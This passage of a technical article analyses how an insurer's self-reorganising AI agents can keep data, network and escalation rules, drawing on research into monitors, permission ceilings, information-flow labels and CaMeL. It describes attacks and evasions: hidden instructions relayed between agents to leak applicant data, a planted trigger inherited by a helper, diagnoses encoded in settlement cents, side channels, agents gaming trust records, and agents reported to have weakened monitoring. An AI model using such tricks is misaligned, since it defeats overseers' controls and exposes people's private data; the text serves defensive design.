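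The proof doesn't depend on the agent's model, prompts or tools, so the result holds after any number of changes to them. The insurer is using the second of the two ways to make the induction work, which is to keep a component outside everything that evolves. But the proof is short because it assumes nearly everything the result needs, and each of those assumptions can fail in practice.

Complete mediation fails if one of the insurer's test machines has its own internet line, which the firewall doesn't cover. Outreach can then run its new tool there and connect to a₃. The monitor works correctly but never receives a request.

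**Sound requests.** Zhang and Zhang give an example showing that the theorem fails without this kind of assumption. A coding agent may read and edit a set of files and run tests on them, but may not use the network. The harness then loads a network tool without notifying the monitor, and the agent runs the tests and sends their output through the new tool. The monitor checks only the request to run tests and admits it because the grant permits it, so the output leaves the system. The agent can repeat this any number of times while the monitor applies its rule correctly.

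One remedy is to check the network connection itself. Another is to have the monitor use an estimate of everything the agent could cause with its current tools. This estimate can't be exact, because the agent is allowed to run arbitrary programs, and predicting what those will do is impossible in general. It has to err on the high side, so the monitor will also refuse some harmless actions.

**Containment.** Outreach creates a helper, and the system gives every new agent a default account with full web access. When the helper requests a₃, the monitor checks the request against the helper's own authority, and the connection opens.

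**Monitor integrity.** If Outreach can edit the firewall's list, it can simply add a₃.

Even when all four assumptions hold, the theorem covers only which effects occur. Zhang and Zhang leave out side channels, which carry information through something other than the permitted effects. An agent could signal a diagnosis to an outsider through the timing of its connections to a₁. The theorem also doesn't cover the user's intent, so Outreach may send a rude or mistaken letter to the right address.

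Confidentiality is the most important omission for the insurer. If one agent may read a medical file and another may write to a₁, each stays within its own ceiling, but together they can break R1. A ceiling is enough to enforce R2, which restricts where connections go, but not R1, which restricts where information ends up.

### Evidence that an agent produces about itself

Many schemes for managing agents give them more freedom as they prove themselves. Suppose the insurer gave Outreach a₂ after 100 letters without a complaint and every address on the internet after 1,000. An agent under an attacker's control can send 1,000 letters that draw no complaints and then connect to any address. So even on the first day, the insurer can guarantee only that Outreach will stay within "every address on the internet". Zhang and Zhang prove that, in general, if an agent can produce all the evidence for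 each promotion, the guarantee is no tighter than the highest stage the agent can reach by its own conduct.

A good record is also weak evidence that Outreach would resist an instruction hidden in a claimant's email, even though it suggests that Outreach writes good letters.

The insurer can still use the record if the ceiling is fixed. If Outreach fakes all 100 letters, P rises only to {a₁, a₂}, the ceiling the owner accepted when issuing the grant. The evidence can therefore be fairly weak, because misjudging it can't raise P above that ceiling. Keeping P below B still reduces the damage from ordinary accidents.

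If the agent can produce the evidence for raising P, the security limit is B, not the current P. To get a tighter guarantee, the insurer has to require something the agent cannot produce, such as a person's signature or a test that somebody else runs. For example, if a₂ needs a signature from the head of claims, Outreach is limited to a₁ until that person signs.

Evidence doesn't normally expire, so P tends to grow until it reaches B and stay there, as when Outreach kept its read access after the storm. Zhang and Zhang suggest dropping any permission the agent has not used for a set number of steps. This reduces exposure to accidents but does not tighten the guarantee, because an agent that earned a permission once can earn it again.

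The model does not help the owner choose B. A high ceiling leaves the theorem true but nearly useless, while a low one keeps interrupting the work. This is a serious problem for a system that evolves, because the owner has to choose B before knowing what the agents will become. It matters less for a rule like R2, where the owner already knows which addresses to list.

### Ceilings in commercial systems

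Amazon's cloud service, AWS, already caps the permissions of ordinary accounts. According to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, an account's own policies grant only the permissions that its permissions boundary also allows. In one example, the boundary limits a user named Shirley to storage, monitoring and computing services. She is then given a policy that allows her to create new users, but the operation fails when she tries. The boundary grants nothing by itself, so with only these two policies Shirley cannot do anything.

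In a longer example, an administrator delegates account creation to an assistant but requires each new account to have a particular boundary. The assistant's permissions policy allows every operation on accounts, but the assistant's own boundary blocks editing or removing boundaries. When the assistant forgets to attach the required boundary to a new account, AWS refuses to create the account.

This arrangement caps a new account's permissions but does not limit them to those of the assistant who creates it. The assistant can create an account with access to stored files that the assistant cannot open, and AWS notes that the administrator is in effect trusting the assistant with those files. An agent with the same powers could reach the files by creating a helper with access to them. AWS's *Understanding permissions* describes a stricter arrangement for temporary delegated access, in which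 the session's policies can restrict the underlying user's permissions but never add to them.

Permissions boundaries also leave a gap, because a policy on a resource, such as a stored password, can grant access directly to a user in the same account even if the boundary omits that permission. In AWS's example, a user reads a secret this way. An explicit prohibition in the boundary would have stopped this, so an owner should write any rule that must never fail as a prohibition rather than just leave the permission out.

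Google Cloud combines its limits differently, as Google Cloud's *Principal access boundary policies* explains. At AWS, an account's boundary and any organisation-wide limit intersect, so adding a limit can only shrink what the account may do. At Google, several boundary policies on one account add up:

- AWS: P = P(granted) ∩ B₁ ∩ B₂
- Google Cloud: P = P(granted) ∩ (B₁ ∪ B₂)

Google Cloud uses policies to limit which resources an account is eligible to access. Attaching a second policy can widen that limit, and removing the last one makes the account eligible for every resource. An insurer using Google Cloud would therefore have to protect the right to attach and detach these policies as carefully as the policies themselves.

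Google's limits cover the identities of AI agents and block access if the check fails with an error. But they fall short of complete mediation because they can block only the permissions that Google supports for this purpose. In Google's example, a policy restricts an employee to the company's own resources, but the employee can still take snapshots of data-processing jobs in other organisations if the policy can't block that permission.

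Ordinary cloud limits apply to accounts, but newer products check an agent's individual tool calls. AWS made one generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools refuses any call that no policy permits. It also refuses a call that one policy permits and another forbids. The policy language also lets software compare an old set of rules with a new one.

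These policies use two kinds of data, which deserve different amounts of trust. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a discount for top-tier customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the model fills in the number of items. At the insurer, a limit on payments would check the amount that the agent writes in the call, so it works only if the payment tool pays exactly that amount, which is again the assumption of sound requests.

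AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* also describes rules that depend on what happened earlier in a session. Such a rule can require an approval before a transfer or keep a running total under a budget. The insurer could write much of the payment half of R3 this way.

The gateway checks only the traffic that passes through it. If Outreach writes a tool that opens its own connection from the machine it runs on, the policies have no effect, so the insurer also needs a network-level barrier. NVIDIA offers one in OpenShell, an open-source system from 2026 for running self-evolving agents. It confines an agent in a sandbox and enforces rules on files, network connections and programs from outside the agent's process. An agent that runs into a limit may propose a change to the rules, but a person makes the final decision.

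According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, OpenShell locks the rules on files when it creates the sandbox, and changing them means destroying the sandbox and building a new one. Network rules can change while the agent is running. Such changes still fit Zhang and Zhang's model if only a person can make them, since each approval then amounts to a new grant. But R2 is a network rule, so a tired employee could approve a request that lets Outreach connect to a₃. The insurer would do better not to let staff approve outside addresses during routine work.

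The boundaries at AWS and Google limit an account's permissions, but they don't provide a transition envelope. If the insurer puts a different model behind Outreach's account, the new model keeps the old permissions. The insurer could build a rough envelope itself by giving each approved version of Outreach its own account and closing that account whenever a change falls outside the list.

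## How can data-sharing rules stay fixed while agents regroup?

A list of which agents may message each other is not enough to enforce R1, even if it doesn't allow Records to message Outreach. Assessor needs files from Records to value claims, and it has to send the results to Outreach, which tells the claimants. If Assessor pastes two sentences from a medical report into its message, Outreach receives medical data even though the list allowed both messages.

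Information can travel along any chain of permitted contacts. To secure R1 with a list alone, the insurer would have to cut every path from Records to Outreach, which would prevent claimants from learning what their claims are worth. The list also goes out of date whenever agents merge, split or create helpers. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, describes the same problem in general terms. Each exchange can be valid while the whole is unsafe, because a summary or a delegation no longer shows where the information came from or what it was for.

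A rule that survives regrouping therefore has to attach to the information itself.

### Labels that travel with the data

In 1976, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed labelling data and arranging the labels in a lattice, which is a set with an order and a way to combine any two members. The notation a ⊑ b means information labelled a may flow to a place labelled b. The join a ⊔ b is the lowest label that is at least as high as both a and b. The insurer can start with two labels, ordinary and medical, where ordinary ⊑ medical and so ordinary ⊔ medical = medical.

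The system then applies three rules:

- Every source has a label. The archive of medical records is medical, and a garage's invoices are ordinary.
- Anything an agent produces gets the join of the labels of everything that went into it.
- Data may enter a place only if their label is no higher than the place's clearance. Outreach and the outgoing mail connection have the clearance "ordinary".

Once Assessor reads a medical report, the system labels everything Assessor writes afterwards as medical and does not deliver it to Outreach. Rewording the report doesn't change the label, because the label depends only on where the content came from. A filter that looks for medical content, by contrast, can miss a clever summary.

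The labels supply the stronger invariant that R1 needs: every item's label is at least as high as the labels of all the sources that influenced it, and no place holds an item above its clearance. The join preserves the first condition at every step, and the delivery check preserves the second. This argument doesn't depend on how many agents there are or what they do. It still works when agents merge if the merged agent takes the join of their labels, and when a helper is created if the helper starts with the label of whatever it inherits.

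In the earlier example, Assessor and Outreach merge. If the owner clears the merged agent for medical data, it may open a medical report to value a claim. Once it does, all its letters count as medical and the mail connection refuses them, so the agent can no longer write to outsiders.

Real systems often use richer labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes labels that specify who may read the data. Under its rule, a tool may send data out only if every recipient is a permitted reader. When an agent combines two items, only readers permitted for both may read the result. An insurer using these labels should list people, companies or mail connections as readers, rather than agents.

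### Why one run is not enough

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined the standard goal for such systems in 1982. Noninterference means that changing the secret inputs never changes what an observer without clearance can see. For R1, take any two runs r and r′ of the claims department, let ord be the ordinary inputs, and let out be everything that Outreach and outsiders receive. Noninterference requires that

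ord(r) = ord(r′) implies out(r) = out(r′),

however much the medical records in the two runs differ.

Labels can fail this test even when every label in a run looks right. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives a decades-old example that also applies to the insurer. Assessor runs a three-step program with two variables, x and y, which both start with the value "yes" and the label "ordinary".

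| Step | The report mentions a heart condition | The report does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the report mentions a heart condition, set x to "no" | x becomes "no" and medical | Skipped, so x stays "yes" and ordinary |
| 2. If x is "yes", set y to "no" | Skipped, so y stays "yes" and ordinary | y becomes "no" and stays ordinary |
| 3. If y is "yes", send a standard letter | The letter goes out | No letter |

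A monitor that updates labels as the program runs detects no violation in either column, because the decision to send the letter depends only on y, which is labeled ordinary. Yet the letter goes out exactly when the claimant has a heart condition. The leak comes from the step the program skipped in the first run, where y kept its value because of a medical fact. Garby and colleagues found this gap in the label tracking of CaMeL, one of the leading security designs for agents.

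Examining a single run is not enough to tell whether a letter leaks information, because that depends on what the system would have done with a different report. If an insurer sends the same standard letter to every claimant, the letter a heart patient receives reveals nothing about their condition.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called requirements of this kind hyperproperties, which are conditions on the whole set of runs a system can produce. R2 is an ordinary property, since each run either contains a forbidden connection or does not. A breach of noninterference has no single bad step at which a monitor could intervene, because each of the two runs would be acceptable in some other system.

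A monitor that observes one run at a time therefore has to approximate, and to be safe it has to block too much. In the example, it could refuse step 1 because a medical fact must not change an ordinary variable. This stops the leak, but it would also stop a harmless program that never uses x again. With language models the approximation is much cruder. Nobody can reliably trace which words in a model's context influenced which words in its answer, so a safe monitor has to assume that every word in the context influenced the whole answer. If Assessor reads one medical report in the morning, its afternoon note about a dented bumper has to be treated as medical too.

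Instead of approximating run by run, one can prove noninterference for every program the agents could write. Garby and colleagues did this for a small programming language for agents. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, their theorem compares the probabilities of outputs rather than single outputs. The theorem covers agents that generate and run code, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. The result still holds when agents modify themselves, as long as all the new code runs in the verified interpreter. At the insurer, that condition would rule out tools that agents write in other languages and run elsewhere.

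### What the caution costs

Security researchers call the steady spread of high labels "label creep". In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how label creep depends on the way agents are organised. Their simulation, which used no language model, ran tasks of 20 interdependent tool calls, some of which brought in sensitive data. Each agent permanently took on the highest label it had encountered. They measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that ran with the high label, since a security policy might block those calls.

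With five agents and four sensitive calls, passing messages through a central coordinator raised this share by about 5 percentage points compared with a network that had exactly the direct links the task needed. A hierarchy added about 4 points and a ring about 3. The increases come from intermediaries, which pick up the label of everything they pass on. Across nine arrangements, the lost usefulness fell almost consistently as the density of direct links rose (a rank correlation of −0.96).

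Using more agents also helped, because each agent's separate context keeps labels from spreading. But somebody has to monitor every link, and a fully connected group of five agents has 10 links, while a group of 20 has 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the loss in every arrangement.

So the insurer's agents can regroup without breaking R1, but the grouping decides how much work R1 blocks. If Supervisor relays every message, it soon carries the medical label and can no longer send Outreach anything. Selection for task success should then favour groups that keep medical work apart, which is the opposite of the pressure on a system without fixed rules. (It would equally favour any trick that gets medical records relabelled as ordinary.)

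No arrangement in the simulation removed the loss, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need ways to lower labels. One approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels this way on an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. That miss rate may be acceptable for a rule whose breaches the insurer can undo, but for R1, a wrongly dropped label can leak a medical record. *APPA* (2026) keeps the strict labels and searches for a permitted way to continue after a block.

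### Releasing labelled data on purpose

The insurer could not operate under strict noninterference. The settlement for an injury depends on the medical report, so the amount is itself medical data, and Outreach could never tell the claimant what it is. To give Outreach the amount, the insurer needs declassification, the deliberate release of labelled data under a policy. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish this from endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, such as letting a claimant's email change the bank account for a payment.

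A release rule can easily allow more than its owner intended. Suppose a rule lets Assessor release "the settlement amount" to the cent. Assessor could then use the two digits after the decimal point to encode any of 100 diagnoses, and an amount such as 4,200.37 euros would still look normal. If the rule rounds the amount to the nearest 50 euros, an agent has to misstate the claim to send a code, and an audit is more likely to catch that.

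FIDES, another leading design, has an optional exception for values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, because they can carry little information. The exception was switched off in FIDES's own evaluation. Garby and colleagues object that on any given run, nobody can distinguish the intended release from a leak that takes the same form. A tiny answer can also have large effects. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a source may only answer yes or no to whether a draft is approved for external release, but that one bit can result in a confidential document leaving the company.

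Once the insurer allows releases, R1 is no longer the complete rule. The invariant becomes that nothing derived from a medical record leaves except the rounded settlement amount, and only by one specified route. The agents must not be able to change that exception, just as they must not be able to raise the ceiling on their permissions.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Both designs defend mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL uses two models. A privileged model reads only the user's instruction and writes a Python program that fixes which tools to call and in what order. A quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted material and returns values to that program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy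 at every tool call. An instruction hidden in a claimant's email can therefore change a value but cannot add a step to the program.

FIDES tracks labels for secrecy and trustworthiness while the agent plans. It can hide a tool's result from the planning model by storing the result in a variable. The model can pass the variable on without reading its contents, so the result's label does not spread to the rest of the plan.

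Such designs can reduce the amount of useful work agents do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, reports a "modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents that use tools. The loss can be much larger with CaMeL. Garby and colleagues found that switching on its policy checks halved its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their own agent, with its checks always on, did about as well as CaMeL without checks and resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. This suggests that much of the loss comes from the particular design, although one set of banking tasks is thin evidence.

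In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), CaMeL and a rival design both resisted all 105 attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks even with their flow policies switched off. Separating planning from the reading of untrusted data was enough to stop these attacks, so the test could not show whether the flow policies would enforce R1 and keep a medical record inside the company.

Regrouping causes a more serious problem, because CaMeL's guarantee for one agent does not carry over to a team. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address.

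1. The database agent fetched the details. Its planning model never read them, so the hidden instruction had no effect.
2. The coordinating agent summarised the details, again without its planning model reading them, and put the summary into a request to the notification agent.
3. The notification agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction. Its planning model read the hidden text and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

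The untrusted label disappeared when data passed between two agents, although each agent handled its own data correctly. An insurer could create the same weakness by splitting one protected agent into two.

The repair, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and in none with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% still matters because an attacker who finds one working route can use it repeatedly. Multi-CaMeL also made the agents less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models. None of these experiments used data policies, so they measure whether an attacker can hijack the agents, and R1 would also need such policies.

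### What a new agent inherits

Creating an agent often transfers data too, because the new agent starts with some of its creator's memory. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) tested this on OpenClaw in *When Child Inherits*. They told its main agent to read out a certain file whenever a user wrote "popcorn". The main agent then created a helper to tell jokes about history, and nobody mentioned the file to the helper. When a user wrote "popcorn" to the helper, it read out the file.

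OpenClaw copied the main agent's whole context into the helper. Using models from five other vendors did not prevent the attacks, because the harness does the copying. Two other systems, Hermes and Agent Zero, start helpers from a narrower prompt, so less of the main agent's context reaches them. Cai and colleagues attribute this to their having fewer features rather than to deliberate security design.

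If Assessor creates a helper to chase a garage for an invoice, full copying gives the helper every medical report in Assessor's context. If a contact list controls sharing, it has no entry for the helper yet. With labels, the helper starts with a medical label and cannot write to the garage until somebody gives it a context without medical data.

The copy also becomes outdated when permissions change. If at ten o'clock a claimant withdraws consent to the use of a report, a helper created at nine still has the report and the old permission to use it. Zhou and Zhang point to related cases, such as a saved result that remains available after the agent has lost access to its source.

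Cai and colleagues propose three invariants for systems that create agents:

- Memory: a helper holds no more than its inheritance setting allows, which may be all of its parent's memory, a selected part or nothing.
- Resources: a helper can use only the tools and services listed for its role.
- Termination: an agent can shut down only the helpers it created itself, except that the main agent can shut down any agent.

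The memory invariant does not protect R1 by itself. If the setting is "all", Assessor's helper may hold every medical report without breaking it. The defence that the paper proposes comes closer. It divides the parent's memory m(a) into labelled segments and gives the helper b only those that its role is cleared to read:

m(b) = { s ∈ m(a) : label(s) ⊑ clearance(role of b) }

To deal with stale copies, the paper proposes a shared log of withdrawn items, which a helper checks before it uses anything from its memory. Because a model may forget to check or ignore the result, a stronger variant has the harness check the log before committing an action. Cai and colleagues argue for each attack that these defences would have worked, but they leave the accurate labelling of memory to future work, and R1 depends on that labelling.

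### Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, June 2026) combines labels, permissions and controlled inheritance in one layer beneath agents that evolve. The agents' programs reach files, networks and each other through this layer. Like the fixed ceiling, it separates what an agent can ask for from what it may affect. It also limits where the agent's information may flow.

The design separates three planes. Operation admission decides whether an action may use a resource. Information-flow admission decides whether data may go to a recipient. The evidence plane records what agents attempted and what happened. Its records never count as permission, so even 1,000 approved letters in the log do not authorize another.

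Let A be the actions that an agent's model can see and request, C its authority over existing or external resources, and M the ceiling for its current task. New skills, tools and helpers enlarge A, but

A grows ⇏ C grows, and A grows ⇏ M grows.

Each operation has to meet all of the following conditions:

OpAdmit = live ∧ capability ∧ ceiling ∧ (policy or human approval) ∧ budget ∧ primitive

That is, the agent's process is running, it holds a capability for the resource, the action lies under the task's ceiling, a fixed policy or a person approves it, enough budget remains, and the action goes through one of the system's own checked operations. A person's approval cannot replace a missing capability. If the action also sends data out, it has to meet a separate set of conditions:

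FlowAdmit = sources and labels verified ∧ (recipient cleared ∨ one-time release) ∧ integrity sufficient

Suppose Outreach wants to send a claimant the settlement amount through a₁. Outreach has the capability to send mail, so the operation passes that check. But the amount comes from a medical report and still has its medical label. If the owner's register of recipients allows medical data to a₁ only with a release, the system asks a person to approve one. The release covers this exact letter from this sender to this recipient, based on these versions of the source files, until a deadline. Changing one word of the letter makes the release invalid. Outreach can use the release only once and cannot pass it on. The amount keeps its medical label, so the next letter needs another release. An insurer that sends 300 such letters a day therefore needs 300 approvals a day.

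These checks stay just as strict when agents regroup. Messages between agents keep their labels, and an agent can receive only the kinds of data it has permission to receive, so no agent can remove a label by sending data through a helper. When the system creates a new agent from a saved copy, it keeps only the saved permissions that are still valid, which partly solves the problem of stale inheritance.

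Zhang organises the implementation around four invariants:

- I1, no implicit authority: a change in what an agent can request never expands its authority over existing resources. The owner can still grant more authority deliberately. An agent also gets access to new objects that it creates, and a trusted installation package may receive access to a fresh private workspace.
- I2, joint admission: every action sent to an outside service meets OpAdmit, and FlowAdmit too if it sends data out. The system checks again immediately before sending. Zhang acknowledges a known exception in the tested version.
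- I3, a durable record: the system records its intention before it first contacts the service, and links every final outcome to the required evidence. One read-only safety check on code repositories may run before this record exists.
- I4, no blind repetition: after a crash, an action with an unknown outcome stays unknown, and restarting the system does not send it again.

The main safety test consisted of 33 scripted tasks in which agents loaded skills, wrote tools, created helpers and reused saved copies. Zhang also ran them on weakened versions and on simple wrappers around tools.

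| Version | Safe tasks (of 33) | Unauthorised effects |
|---|---|---|
| Full Agent libOS | 33 | 0 of 119 |
| Permissions not narrowed for new agents | 32 | 1 of 120 |
| Agents' memory areas not separated | 31 | 2 of 121 |
| Checks on actions do not require approval | 33 | 0 of 118 |
| Wrapper that asks for confirmation | 13 | 20 of 64 |
| Plain tool wrapper | 13 | 20 of 29 |

The full version also refused none of the 119 permitted actions. Two of the removed protections mattered in these tasks. Removing the approval requirement led to no unauthorised effect, so the test provides little evidence about that requirement. No language model chose the actions, so the zeros show that the checks worked on 33 prepared cases, not how often a determined agent would get past them.

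Another 42 runs used a real model, all with the same configuration. Twelve were longer jobs, such as making a partial refund on a customer website that contained a hidden instruction, and all twelve were safe and successful. The other 30 compared two ways of presenting tools to the model. All 30 reached the right result, and 26 were correct in every respect, including the route they took and how they finished.

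Agent libOS also relies on the operating system, the database, the outside services and the person who approves releases to work correctly. An agent with permission to run ordinary programs can use them to bypass the system's checks. Zhang does not claim to have proved noninterference, and the labels no longer restrict data that a trusted recipient has received.

### Channels nobody counted

Labels do not close side channels, which include anything one agent can change and another can observe, such as file names, the order in which jobs finish, or whether a request failed.

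CaMeL shows how small such a channel can be. Its interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that does not track labels and restarts the program when the policy blocks it. Whether the policy blocks the program can depend on a secret. Garby and colleagues point out that an attacker who can exploit repeated attempts could extract the whole secret, one yes-or-no answer at a time. Their theorem, like most such guarantees, allows some leakage through whether a program finishes, so the insurer would still have to limit retries.

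OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through a service for installing software, which nobody had counted as a communication channel.

For R1, the insurer needs a list of everything that both a medical agent and an outward-facing agent can reach, such as shared folders, job queues, caches and error logs. A new tool can add to that list overnight. The insurer can keep the list manageable by giving agents no shared storage or services by default. A tool written by Records then cannot open a route to Outreach until the owner has added and labelled it.

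## How can escalation paths stay open while coordination changes?

Unlike R1 and R2, R3 can fail by omission, for example if Records finds that somebody has copied a folder of medical files and tells nobody. Alarms also tend to pass through other agents, so a change in who reports to whom can stop them.

### What refusing actions can achieve

Fred Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only stop a program that is about to break one. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. Such a rule has to meet three conditions:

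1. It judges each run by itself, because the monitor sees only one run.
2. Later steps cannot repair a breach. The monitor can't see the future, so it has to stop a run that currently breaks the rule, even if the next step would have put things right.
3. Every bad run breaks the rule after a finite number of steps, so that the monitor has a moment to act.

Together, these conditions describe safety properties, but "every alarm eventually reaches a human" is a liveness property, so no monitor of this kind can enforce it. Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except serving that customer, but it can't prevent the seller from doing nothing.

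Even some safety properties can't be enforced by stopping the agents. One is the alarm rule with its 30-minute limit, because the clock keeps running if the agents are stopped at minute 29. Schneider points out that a limit counted in program steps would be enforceable, because a halted program takes no more steps.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert their own. These added powers let a monitor enforce more rules, such as one requiring a program that does anything to eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back the program's actions until the audit has taken place. At the insurer, such a monitor could phone the person on duty whenever an agent raises an alarm.

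It still could not supply the person's answer. Ligatti and colleagues also show that these monitors cannot enforce "everything opened is eventually closed" when several things can be open at once. The same problem arises with alarms. If each new alarm arrives before anyone answers the previous one, at least one alarm is always open, even though people answer every alarm. A monitor that held the agents' work until no alarm was open would never release it.

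### A deadline and a precondition

The insurer can make the alarm rule more useful in two ways. One is the deadline already in R3, which makes a failure visible at minute 31. Before then, the alarm system can call a deputy after 10 minutes and the head of the department after 20. The insurer can also add a rule that a monitor is able to enforce:

*If an alarm about a claim has waited more than 30 minutes, no agent may make a payment or send a letter on that claim.*

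This doesn't ensure that anybody hears the alarm, but it limits what the agents can do in the meantime.

The other repair is to make a human's answer a precondition. "Tell a human about every large payment" becomes "do not pay until a human has answered", which is how the payment half of R3 already works. The monitor admits a payment of x euros to recipient r on claim c only if

x ≤ 5,000, or a named human has already approved exactly (c, x, r).

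*On Obligations* (Hilty, Basin and Pretschner) calls conditions on the past or present "provisions" and commitments about the future "obligations". A system can check a provision when it grants access, but it cannot guarantee then that anyone will meet an obligation. The precondition turns an obligation to report into a provision. The report must come before the action because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) puts it, a question asked after an irreversible action is notification rather than control.

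With a precondition, a broken route delays payments instead of releasing them, and claimants soon complain. But a precondition only works if there is an action to block. Records isn't waiting for permission to do anything when it finds the copied folder, so its alarm will only get through if the route works.

Software can at least keep a duty from being lost. Soni also model-checked an agent that plans, calls tools and learns, and found that it honoured its obligations under conflict in all 273 reachable states of the model. Such a proof covers the agent's side of the duty but can't show that a person will respond when the agent escalates.

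### A route from every agent to a person

To find out whether alarms can get through, the insurer can draw its agents as a graph. Let A be the set of agents and H the set of people on duty, with an arrow from u to v if u can send v a message. The alarm rule then needs

for every a ∈ A, there is an h ∈ H with a →* h,

where →* means "along one or more arrows". At the start, every route goes through Supervisor:

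Intake, Assessor, Records, Outreach → Supervisor → head of claims

Suppose most of Supervisor's messages go to Assessor, so the agents merge Supervisor into Assessor. The merged agent takes over the work queue but keeps Assessor's list of contacts, which contains no human. The other agents now send their messages to Assessor:

Intake, Records, Outreach → Assessor → nobody

This one change cuts all four remaining agents off from people. Claims may move faster with one fewer step, so the merger looks like an improvement by the system's own measures. Payments above 5,000 euros stop, and the insurer will hear about that within days. Alarms also stop, but a manager who receives none may conclude that nothing is wrong.

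*From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) states the general principle that a system must preserve the ability to intervene, or hand it off, as dependencies change. In this case, Supervisor had a line to the head of claims, but nobody handed it off.

A program could have caught this by searching the graph backwards from the people on duty, which is quick even with thousands of agents. However, a route doesn't guarantee that an alarm will arrive, since every agent along it has to forward the alarm. If each one forwards 95% of alarms, a chain of three forwards about 86%. The alarm may also be about an agent on the route. For example, a report about Supervisor is of little use if Records has to send it through Supervisor.

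A better condition is that every agent still has an escalation route if any one other agent is removed. The insurer's original arrangement fails this test too, because every route depends on Supervisor.

### A separate channel for each agent

The simplest way to meet the stronger condition is to give every agent its own line to a person and keep those lines where the agents can't change them. Whenever the system starts an agent, including a merged agent or a temporary helper, a component outside the agents creates its line. If the component can't create one, the agent doesn't start. Agents cannot close, filter or read each other's lines. When an agent is dismissed, the alarms it has already raised stay in the queue.

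The rule "every running agent has its own line to a person" then holds through any reorganisation, by induction. It is true at the start, each new agent starts with a line, and mergers and dismissals remove only the lines of agents that no longer exist. Changing who talks to whom inside the group doesn't affect the lines.

The lines also have to comply with the other two rules. An alarm from Records may quote a medical report, so the alarm queue and the people who read it need clearance for medical data, or the label check behind R1 will block the alarm. If an outside company places the phone calls, its address has to be one of the two in R2, and the call should mention only that an alarm is waiting.

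A separate line helps an honest agent report a problem, but an agent that causes one may not report itself. The insurer therefore still needs outside monitoring that its agents can't weaken. Two of OpenAI's agents did weaken monitoring.

### Open routes that fail anyway

An alarm can fail even when every line works, most simply because there are too many alarms for people to handle. Suppose five agents each raise ten alarms a day, and a person needs six minutes for each alarm, or five hours in total. If the five agents become fifteen and each still raises ten alarms, the work takes fifteen hours a day, and one person can no longer keep up. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures that include oversight saturating faster than humans can intervene. A separate queue for each agent at least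 prevents one faulty agent from burying the others' alarms.

Summaries can also hide an alarm. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, warn that condensing an agent's context can drop subtle safety constraints. Condensing an alarm can similarly leave out why it matters. Records might report that an unknown account has opened 40 medical files, which Supervisor's evening summary turns into "file requests up this week". The person on duty should get the original message, with any summary beside it.

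The contact may also have left the company while their mailbox still accepts messages, so the graph looks intact. Yang and colleagues treat the membership of a group of agents as part of its security state, because agents join, leave and change roles. The same applies to the people who receive the alarms. The insurer can send a test alarm every day and count an alarm as delivered only when somebody answers it.

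### When every agent leaves the problem to another

Agents may also fail to raise an alarm because each treats the problem as another agent's job, which social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this by asking a single agent and, separately, a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both on the test data, so the result showed which goal the agents had favoured.

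In the team, a manager split the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't message one another. All nine ran on the same model. The researchers tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the two less capable models.

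The researchers then tried changes to the team and repeated the experiment with a program that recommends news articles. The safety score for this program was the share of its recommendations that were not misinformation. The table gives the average gain over the plain team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
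| Team with a group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

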